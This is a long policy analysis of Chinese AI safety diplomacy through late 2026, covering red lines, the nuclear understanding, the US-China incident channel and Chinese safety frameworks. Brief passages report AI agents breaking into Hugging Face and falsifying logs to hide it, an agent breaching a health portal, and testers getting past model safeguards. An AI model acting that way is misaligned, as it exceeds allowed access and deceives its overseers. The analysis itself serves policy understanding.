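China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. According to the passages MIRI quotes, AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and many of its risks are "inherently international in nature". The declaration bans no capability and sets no threshold at which a developer must stop, so any government could agree to it, whatever it planned to build. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) groups the signing with other diplomatic efforts, including a joint statement with France on AI governance and the pursuit of intergovernmental talks.

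China moved no closer to accepting a red line at later summits. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from other countries agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks, but China did not sign their statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. PTI's *China slams Vance's 'authoritarian regimes' jibe on accessing AI* reported that the United States did not. Signing it would not have limited any frontier model, so this difference is little evidence of which government takes catastrophic risk more seriously.

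### Autonomous weapons

Chinese diplomats use stronger language about weapons. In 2023 China's UN ambassador told the Security Council that countries must ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur", according to MIRI's memo. In 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, wanted to prevent "lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention", CoinGeek reported.

A ban on weapons with no human intervention might not cover a drone swarm that chooses its own targets, because the officer who switches it on has intervened once. *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), welcomes China's approach, which divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones that states should prohibit and "acceptable" ones that they should regulate. This gives China a red line in principle, but if China defines "unacceptable" narrowly,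 its army would give up almost nothing.

A ministry spokesperson quoted by TRT World also left room for some AI influence on war decisions. He warned against letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" but did not say how much influence would be excessive. He also warned against giving algorithms power over life and death, and said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control.

The first two international summits on military AI each produced a non-binding text. China supported the call to action from The Hague in 2023 but not the more detailed blueprint from Seoul in 2024.

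China's military aims are another reason for caution about these statements. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries do. Reserving decisions for people would sacrifice some of that speed. Unlike the general statements made so far, a precise commitment to human control would therefore require China to give up a military advantage, which would make it stronger evidence of China's intentions.

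### The nuclear understanding of 2024

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, as quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). The official Chinese summary echoed this statement. The leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which is too vague to count as a red line.

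The nuclear sentence is better evidence than anything from the AI summits, because Beijing had to change its public position. In June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, an official on Biden's National Security Council, said that the United States did not want autonomous systems anywhere near a decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and that China did not agree, The Washington Times (2024) reported. China agreed five months later, and had never made such a statement before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Xi also used his meeting with Biden to criticise American export controls, but there is no sign that he received anything on chips in return.

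The understanding covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. AI could still watch for incoming missiles, pick targets or recommend a launch. If an AI system wrongly reported an attack and a leader had ten minutes to respond, the leader would formally make the decision, as the understanding requires, but largely on the system's advice. MIRI's memo describes Xi as having agreed that AI "should not be given control of nuclear weapons", which sounds broader than what the two governments published.

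It also has no mechanism for inspection, and BusinessLIVE found it unclear whether further talks would follow. Two years later, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration at their own summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) lists its four points, none of which concerns AI: a pledge to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on subjects including AI, but does not quote any such pledge.

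### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met that day before Putin joined them. Four accounts of what they agreed about AI have come out, and they do not match.

Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the most specific one in a television interview the next day. According to The Straits Times, he first said that the two leaders had agreed that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He then said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". His first statement covers every military decision, but the second covers only the launch of a major operation, so under the second an army could let software choose targets once a general had approved the operation.

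Trump was less specific, telling reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Nobody has announced what the guardrails would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought at least minimal limits would be good, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions.

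The official Chinese account contains neither the military point nor the guardrails. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not report that Trump agreed. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reported that Xi had already used almost the same words at the White House in September.

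VOA's finding that no written statement included the military point matters a good deal because in 2024 both governments put the nuclear understanding in writing, in similar words, on the day of the meeting. The three governments also had time to write things down in Shenzhen, where they published nearly identical versions of the peace declaration within hours. Russia had opposed language like the 2024 understanding elsewhere, which may be why the three-way text left out AI. But that would not explain why Beijing and Washington said nothing about AI in a text of their own.

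Bessent is still a serious witness because he sat in on the meeting, according to a list of attendees in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*). But he had a reason to make the result sound firm, since he was presenting it as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. The list includes no defence minister or general from either country, although Xi himself commands China's armed forces. The two leaders could agree on a principle without their generals, but they are unlikely to have defined "major" or "involved".

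Trump and Xi most likely agreed in conversation that people should stay in charge of serious military decisions, and left everything else open. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Beijing had not publicly denied Bessent's account.

### Slowing development

A limit on AI development would be the most demanding red line, and Beijing has shown no interest in one. Its clearest statement came in September 2026, when Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to an essay by Anthropic head Dario Amodei calling for a global slowdown. Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as quoted in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

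Guo's reply is weaker evidence of a refusal than it looks. Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and had asked Washington to keep restricting advanced chips so that the United States stayed ahead. China would have had to stay behind permanently as well as slow down. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Even a Chinese official who was terrified of losing control of AI might have rejected those terms.

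Trump rejected a slowdown on the same day as Guo, calling efforts to bring one about part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead. Later that month, after the Washington summit at which the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. David Sacks's claim that China had "already rejected" slowing down is therefore misleading. There is no public record of Washington ever offering Beijing a joint slowdown that it could have rejected.

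Xi could still have offered in September to slow down if the United States did. With Trump so firmly opposed, China would have run little risk of having to keep the promise, and it would have looked like the responsible power. A government motivated mainly by status or by fear had good reason to make the offer. Xi's silence fits the growth-first account a little better than either of those, because a government determined to catch up would not want to be held to such a promise later.

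Some Chinese experts object to red lines for a different reason. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, prefers graded levels of response to a single fixed line. Framework 2.0 takes a similar approach with its five risk grades. Grading lets governments start with mild measures before they are certain of the danger, which is useful because nobody can say exactly when a model becomes too dangerous. But a government can keep moving up the scale without reaching a point where it has to stop. A graded system would amount to a red line only if developers could not build or release a model in the top grade, and Framework 2.0 has no such rule.

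### Which commitments could an outsider check?

A red line reassures a rival only if the rival can find out when someone crosses it. The commitments differ greatly in this respect.

| Commitment | Whom it commits | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing red lines of scientists, March 2024 | The signatories, personally | Some abilities of open-weight models after release |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | The government, in general terms | Nothing specific |
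| Statements on autonomous weapons | The government, as a negotiating position | Whether China signs a treaty, but not how its weapons work |
| Nuclear understanding, November 2024 | The government, politically | Official statements, but not its command systems |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Unclear | Nothing until both governments publish the wording |

The scientists' red lines are not binding, but they are the easiest to check. Anyone with enough computing power can download a Chinese open-weight model and test whether it helps with weapons design, copies itself or deceives its testers. The British institute did not need Beijing's permission to discover how Kimi K3 got around its restrictions. But outsiders cannot test a model that a company keeps private, and their tests may miss an ability that a more skilled user would find.

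Human control of nuclear weapons is the opposite case. Xi himself made the commitment, but no foreign inspector will see China's launch procedures, and satellites can't photograph software. The United States would be just as unwilling to open its own command systems to inspection. Each government has to rely on the other's self-interest, which is probably sound here, since few leaders would want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war.

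### The verdicts

**Nuclear weapons.** The prediction that China would accept a red line **came true**. Beijing initially refused Washington's request, then agreed. This gives some support to the modest version of the partnership view, because it shows that patient diplomacy can move Beijing. It is weak evidence for the middle version, because Xi almost certainly had no plan to let software launch missiles and so gave up nothing he wanted. All three accounts of Chinese motives predict that he would eventually agree.

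**Other military uses.** Whether China accepted a red line here **cannot yet be judged**, because Bessent's account is specific but Beijing has not confirmed it. Two of the twelve predictions can still be scored because their criteria are stricter. McGuire's forecast that nuclear weapons would remain the only case **came true**, since the two governments have not both confirmed a wider limit. Triolo's hope for shared red lines **did not come true**, since both governments would have had to announce one. If Bessent's word were enough, McGuire's forecast would be false and Triolo's hope partly true. A joint text with Bessent's wording would overturn both verdicts. Either government could propose one, so they share responsibility for its absence so far.

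The expectation that China would accept a red line on AI development **did not come true**. McGuire and Sheehan's forecast that China would accept no binding, verifiable limit on its AI development **came true**. Trump would have blocked any joint limit, so its absence is almost no evidence against the demanding version. But Beijing chose not to offer even a conditional slowdown, which counts slightly in favour of the growth-first account.

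## How did Beijing respond to US proposals?

Beijing has twice agreed to hold official talks with Washington about AI risk, and both times the first session came months later. In September 2026 it accepted within five days an American proposal for an incident channel. But the two governments have published no rules for using the channel, and it is not publicly known whether the next session of the dialogue, planned for 27 November, took place.

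| Proposal | Beijing's answer | Delay | Result by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official AI talks, November 2023 | Agreed at the summit | Six months to the first session | One meeting, in Geneva, with no joint statement |
| New official talks, May 2026 | Agreed at the summit | 18 weeks to the first session | One known session, in New York |
| Incident channel, 20 September 2026 | Agreed | Five days | An agreement with no known start date |
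| Exchange of methods for testing models, 10 November 2026 | Not public | Not known | Not known |

### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to start official AI talks when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious about an emergency line for AI, an idea the two countries returned to three years later. Sullivan told the newspaper that both men were convinced in principle but felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

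The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, and that the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the science and industry ministries also took part. Singer's description of American technical experts facing Chinese foreign policy specialists is therefore roughly right, but it omits the Chinese agencies that deal with AI. In Geopolitechs' interpretation, Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much like earlier talks on climate.

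The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rule. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected strongly to the chip controls. Both governments still described the talks as constructive and said they wanted to continue.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was ever as uninterested in human-level AI as it claimed. He told the Los Angeles Times that the heads of China's top labs had complained openly about their lack of computing power, and that some had said they might never catch up. If he is right, the Chinese delegation may have raised chips because they mattered most to it, rather than because it had nothing to say about safety. Either way, the Geneva talks fit the growth-first account about as well as the bargaining explanation.

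### The gap of 2025

The next official session took place 28 months later. Biden was president for the first eight of those months, and some diplomacy continued, including the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. Washington was largely responsible for the lack of a session over the next sixteen, from Trump's inauguration to the Beijing summit. Sullivan said the incoming team's approach to AI was "far more laissez-faire" and that the team did not seem interested in the dialogue.

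Geopolitechs also calls the new administration lukewarm, and says the two governments dealt mostly with chip controls and computing power in this period. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. Neither account describes Beijing pressing for a second session, but Washington was not offering to meet, so it would be unfair to treat the gap as a Chinese refusal.

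### From the Beijing summit to New York

Claude Mythos changed minds in the White House that spring. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were considering talks on unexpected model behaviour, autonomous weapons and misuse of open-source tools. Bessent was leading the American side and waiting for Beijing to name a counterpart. Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, had joined discussions about setting up a channel, and the Chinese embassy in Washington said China was ready to talk about reducing AI risks.

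On 19 May, a few days after the summit, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Xi and Trump had agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. The White House had not yet formally announced it. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that these were "a little hard" to agree on while the two countries were competing. Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors".

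Karson and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that Bessent expected the discussions to begin within four to eight weeks. The first session took place on 20 September, more than 18 weeks after the summit on 14 May.

That session was part of a day of trade talks at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* reports that Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng for about eight hours. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, and his Chinese counterpart, Li Chenggang, also attended. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of incidents such as security threats, and that they had agreed to meet again.

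The Chinese account was much shorter. The Xinhua report in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered AI in one sentence, at the end of a summary of the trade talks. Four days later, a Commerce Ministry spokesman confirmed that He and Bessent had held their first AI dialogue "under the trade mechanism" and said the two sides would stay in close touch through the same mechanism (translated from National Business Daily's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026).

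### Who caused the delay?

Neither government has explained the ten-week slip. The best evidence that Beijing was slow is the report that Washington was waiting for a Chinese counterpart, but it predates the summit. The July rumour that Cai Qi might attend suggests that outsiders, at least, did not know whom Beijing would send. On 7 September a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry to confirm that talks were coming within weeks. Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied only that the two sides were in communication about AI, according to Phoenix's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？外交部回应* (2026).

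Washington may have contributed too. Trump had mixed feelings about guardrails, and putting his treasury secretary in charge tied the AI talks to trade. The New York session took place during the eighth round of trade negotiations and just before Xi's state visit, so the date may have depended on those events more than on anyone's reluctance to discuss AI.

Bessent's forecast also looks too hopeful given that the first dialogue took six months to arrange. The four-month delay was shorter than that, so it is very weak evidence about how much Beijing wanted to talk.

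The choice of negotiators is hard to interpret for a similar reason. In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, and China's reliance on diplomats looked like a lack of interest in the technical questions. In 2026 Washington chose Bessent, its top economic official. He Lifeng already dealt with Bessent on trade, so he was an obvious counterpart whatever Beijing thought of AI risk.

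### Two versions of one agreement

Trump and Xi confirmed the plan at their Washington summit. Late on Friday 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet, which Berkowitz (2026) quotes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xinhua published the Chinese version the next day in *Urgent* (2026).

| Point | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "super intelligence" or "SI", a term both sides agreed to use | "artificial intelligence (AI)" |
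| The talks | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on AI |
| Their subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| The channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
| Purpose of the channel | To help defuse serious incidents | Not stated |

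The two versions match on almost every important point. The disagreement about the name matters because "super intelligence" usually refers to systems far beyond human ability, while the White House uses it for AI in general. Someone who read only the American title might think Beijing had agreed to discuss the most extreme risks, but the text contains no such agreement.

The Chinese text does not state a purpose for the channel, a small difference that could matter later. The White House describes the channel as a tool for serious incidents. Under the Chinese wording, either side could use it for any incident involving AI, or argue that a particular incident did not belong there. The White House text is also vague, since it does not define "serious".

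Trump wrote on the morning of the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, standing beside him, Xi repeated his call to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the contrast let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. Xi risked nothing by repeating the call, since Trump had just ruled out anything more demanding.

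### What the incident channel lacks

An incident channel needs rules for what to report, people to send and receive reports, and a procedure for following up, but none of these is public. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House text also gives no start date. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent still spoke of a channel the two sides had agreed to establish. There is no sign that anyone has used it.

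If an AI agent run by an American company broke into a hospital network in Chongqing, the company would have to notice and tell the US government before Washington could alert Beijing. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and Karson and Koh call the existing systems in both countries underdeveloped. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, but it does not specify when China would notify a foreign government.

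American officials would then have to decide whether the break-in was serious enough to report. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to cover incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. An accident is easier to report, since a government that reports its own deliberate attack is admitting to a hostile act. Neither government has said whether the channel covers both.

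If the officials decided to report the break-in, they would need to reach someone in Beijing who understood the message. Triolo thinks each side would need technical staff for this, perhaps in its existing AI safety institutions. CnAISDA's members could usefully do this job, but no public document assigns it to them. It is also unclear what Beijing could do after the alert. It might ask for the agent's logs or ask the company to shut the agent down, but the Americans might refuse either request in order to protect commercial or military secrets.

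This example is fairly realistic. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Both cases involved American models, so Washington might have to send many of the first alerts. The channel could therefore be more awkward for the United States than one would expect of something it proposed.

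Older hotlines between the two countries have a poor record. Karson and Koh report that nobody in Beijing answered when Washington called after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. The two defence ministries have a separate telephone link, but calls require 48 hours' notice, during which an AI agent could spread through many networks.

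Some Chinese commentators see the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by state media, interviewed people involved in the talks for *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which appeared in 华尔街见闻. Someone close to the Chinese negotiators said the two sides had very little time in September, so they would take up specific issues in November. The article suggested that they first define a major risk and decide which behaviour counts as serious loss of control. It suggested that they then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a side fails to report.

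The suggestion of consequences for not reporting goes beyond anything in the September texts, but it comes from a media account, not the government. The article also called for talks that give China a full part and let more countries be heard, which fits the bargaining explanation as well as it fits a concern about safety.

### The session planned for 27 November

Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Washington wanted the two sides to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim was for each country to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do about them at home.

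The date of the first meeting was uncertain from the start. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when it would be and whether senior officials would attend, and Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. VOA's experts expected the talks around the time of the Shenzhen summit. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* then reported that both governments had confirmed a session for 27 November and that their teams had been working on the agenda and participant list. A caption in Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before that date, still gave only the month.

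News searches in English and Chinese up to 4 December found no report that the session took place. The governments may have met quietly or postponed the session without much publicity. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but their conversation was not a substitute for a working session on testing methods.

This gap in the record matters more than the summer delay. The session was planned for eleven days after a new American chip restriction, so it would have been a good test of whether Beijing's interest in safety talks depends on concessions.

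### Did China keep talking after the new chip rule?

The American rule of 16 November on remote access requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead, and Guo accused Washington of "economic coercion", as translated from etnet's *特朗普稱只會向中國賣舊款芯片* (2026).

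Beijing generally kept talking, although this would have been a natural moment to stop if it talked about safety only to get chips. Xi told Trump on 19 November that the two countries should coordinate on AI safety, and the Chinese summary of the meeting did not mention chips. Military officials from both sides met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss dangerous encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A working group on farm trade held its first meeting in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, as Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reported.

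These meetings show that Beijing did not break off relations over the rule, but they are poor evidence of how it responded on AI. China has its own reasons to discuss soybeans and naval accidents, and it could have kept those talks going while quietly delaying the AI session in protest.

Relations also worsened at the end of the month. On 1 December the Commerce Ministry complained about the restrictions on remote computing and about sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. China had just imposed export controls on some advanced robots, and Washington had announced plans for 20 per cent tariffs, as The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reported. If the AI session was delayed, the chip rule would be only one of several possible reasons.

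Sceptics can also explain why Beijing would keep talking. Trump said before the Shenzhen meeting that it would be unwise to "insult China just before you get there", and American media reported that he had put off tougher chip limits. Head Topics adds that he suggested the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Friendly meetings may therefore have won Beijing some US restraint on chip controls without a formal deal. Kuo Yu-jen of National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan thinks China's goal was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking", according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*.

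On this account, we would expect a government hoping for later concessions to keep talking. Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests in September. Beijing agreed to the incident channel that week without any announced change to the controls. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the same round of summits also produced tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether the AI agreement was a separate decision or a small part of that package.

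The strongest sceptical claim, that Beijing talks only to get chips, is still hard to believe. In late November China and Australia agreed to set up their own dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications, as United Daily News' *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制* reported. China cannot have expected chips from that agreement, because Australia has no power to loosen American export controls, though it may have wanted status or influence.

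The other is that Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips they are allowed to buy. Udinmwen reported that Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the best processor available to them under licence, and attributed it to China's effort to build its own. Beijing may still want newer chips or the machines that make them. But if it prefers domestic chips to the H200, loosening controls on similar products would do little to persuade it to cooperate on safety.

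### The verdicts

As predicted, China agreed to official talks, first in 2023 and again in 2026, and most of the gap in between was Washington's choice. This supports the modest version of the partnership view, but only weakly, because agreeing to talks commits China to little and all three accounts predict that it would accept them.

**Speed.** Bessent's forecast did not come true. Both governments counted the New York session as the first meeting of the new dialogue, so ten weeks is the better figure for the delay. Bloomberg, in a question in October, treated the first meeting as still to come, which would make the delay at least twenty weeks. There is too little evidence to blame either side for the delay.

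The talks partly fulfilled the hope that they would give the two countries a working way to exchange information about AI dangers. The countries have agreed to a channel and a dialogue, but there is no public sign that the channel works or that they have exchanged any test methods. Both governments share responsibility for this shortfall. McGuire said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel, which VOA covered, that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

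Three of the twelve predictions **cannot yet be judged**:

- Sullivan implied that Beijing would reject or ignore most American proposals that placed the same duties on both countries. Since he spoke, the incident channel is the only such proposal with a clear public offer and a clear public answer, and Beijing accepted it. One case leans against his prediction but cannot settle a claim about most cases.
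- McGuire expected Chinese negotiators to use safety talks to gain access to technology. No public account of the AI part of the New York session mentions chips, and there is no account at all of a November session. If everything Xi asked for during the summit week counted as part of the talks, the prediction would probably be true in part.
- Singer thought that this time could be different, which would mean technical experts from China discussing tests for extreme risks. The known participants in New York were trade and finance officials, and the best opportunity for such a discussion was the session on 27 November.

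A published account of that session could show whether at least Singer's prediction was right. The bargaining explanation would look much weaker if China sent engineers to discuss testing eleven days after losing access to chips. If Beijing instead cancelled because of the chip rule, the sceptics would have their best evidence since Geneva.

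## Did Chinese AI companies adopt safety frameworks and follow them?

Most of China's leading AI companies have promised to test their models for severe risks, but there is much less evidence that they have written rules for what to do if a test finds one. Zhipu, a Beijing developer that calls itself Z.ai abroad, has gone furthest. In August 2026 it delayed publishing a new model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, and in November it helped write a safety framework. But it did publish the weights, and outside testers easily got past the safeguards.

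A company can sign a pledge without writing any rules, or write rules and ignore them. Promises, frameworks, published tests and changed behaviour should therefore be judged separately.

### What the companies promised

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had also approached other Chinese companies. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the signatories agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

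They also promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would do this, and the organisers expected them by the Paris summit of February 2025. Just before that summit, MLex (2025) reported that more Chinese companies had joined. Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories that spring. AI Frontiers found that none of them had kept the promise by the autumn.

The pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 covers more ground but asks for less where it matters most. It came from the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT. The signatories, which also include Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, agreed to:

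- fund dedicated safety teams
- test their models rigorously, for example by attacking them
- protect their data
- secure their software and hardware
- be more open about their systems and allow outside oversight
- research the safety of advanced AI, especially agents and robots.

The pledge also has a line on safety measures for open-source projects, which the Seoul text lacks. But Singer points out that the Seoul commitments are mainly about red lines and what a company will do when a model reaches one. A company could keep the whole Chinese pledge without naming any capability that would stop a release. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show support for AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies. That explanation fits the growth-first account.

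CAICT does some checking, but companies that do not comply face no penalty. It asked the signatories to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, and encouraged them to share their methods, referring them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. That July, some companies, reportedly including DeepSeek, described how they had carried out the pledge. A newer version of the pledge asks signatories to examine the abuse of AI in "frontier fields" more closely, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says may refer to catastrophic misuse.

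Industry pledges sometimes turn into law in China. Singer notes that the same alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, but no such rules have followed on catastrophic risks.

### The Shanghai framework

China's most detailed framework for advanced models came from a state-backed laboratory and a social enterprise, not a company. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and a second version in July 2026. The framework is separate from TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which also has a version 2.0. The two organizations intended it as a model for developers, who are not required to adopt it.

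The framework sets red lines and yellow lines. A red line marks an outcome nobody should accept, such as a model that makes it easier to obtain and spread harmful biological agents. The other red lines cover cyberattacks, chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. A yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching a red line. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which sets out the idea behind the lab's safety work, had already proposed that models below the yellow line should need only basic testing.

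These lines sort models into three zones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the zones to models that anyone can download. Zhipu helped to write it, together with Concordia AI.

| Zone | What the developer should do | What this means for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard precautions | Publish the weights in full |
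| Yellow | Add safeguards and get authorisation | Release in stages, or only to approved users |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend the release; nobody can recall weights that are already public |

Assessors place a model by considering what it can do, who might misuse it and where people will use it. For example, a model that can plan experiments with viruses is less dangerous inside a secure laboratory than on a public website, because fewer people with bad intentions can reach it.

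Shanghai AI Lab has published results from tests under the framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered seven risk areas and found no model in the red zone. No model had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were good at changing people's minds. For biology, the framework prescribes question sets such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. Such questions measure what a model knows better than they measure whether it could guide a beginner through laboratory work.

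*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an update published in February 2026, covered cyberattacks, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Three of these five areas bear directly on loss of control. The update did not cover biological weapons, although the framework has a red line for them. The lab made the cyber scenarios more complex, tested whether models could persuade one another, studied how agents go wrong as they add to their own memories and tools, and tried out countermeasures.

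The lab has no authority over developers, so a company whose model falls in the yellow zone can release it without adding safeguards.

### Zhipu's framework for open weights

The November 2026 framework begins with the control a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, ban abusers, and fix or withdraw the model. It loses these options once people have downloaded the weights. Tse and colleagues conclude that danger thresholds should be lower for open models, so an ability that is tolerable in a model the company controls may make an open model too risky to publish.

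They recommend that developers attack their own model before release by retraining a copy for harmful purposes and measuring what a well-funded attacker could get out of it. This matters because a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has also defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data seems to last much longer, although a user can still give the model the missing information later.

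This is far more specific than TC260's second framework, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying on open-source risks. But it is a guide for developers in general, and Zhipu does not promise in it to apply the recommendations to its next model. It also gives no score at which an open release becomes too dangerous. Instead, it recommends a "holistic judgment" that also considers how well society could cope with the harm. That is sensible, since a hacking tool does less damage where defences are good, but it makes it hard for outsiders to show that a developer has failed to follow the guide.

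The framework also leaves loss of control out of its list of risks. Tse and colleagues explain that they know of no substantial evidence that open release makes this danger worse than closed release does. They may be right about today's models, but the omission seems strange, because if an open model began to copy itself or resist correction, its developer could not switch off the copies.

There is too little evidence to say whether DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Xiaomi have published their own safety frameworks. They may also have internal rules that nobody outside the companies has seen.

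### What developers publish with their models

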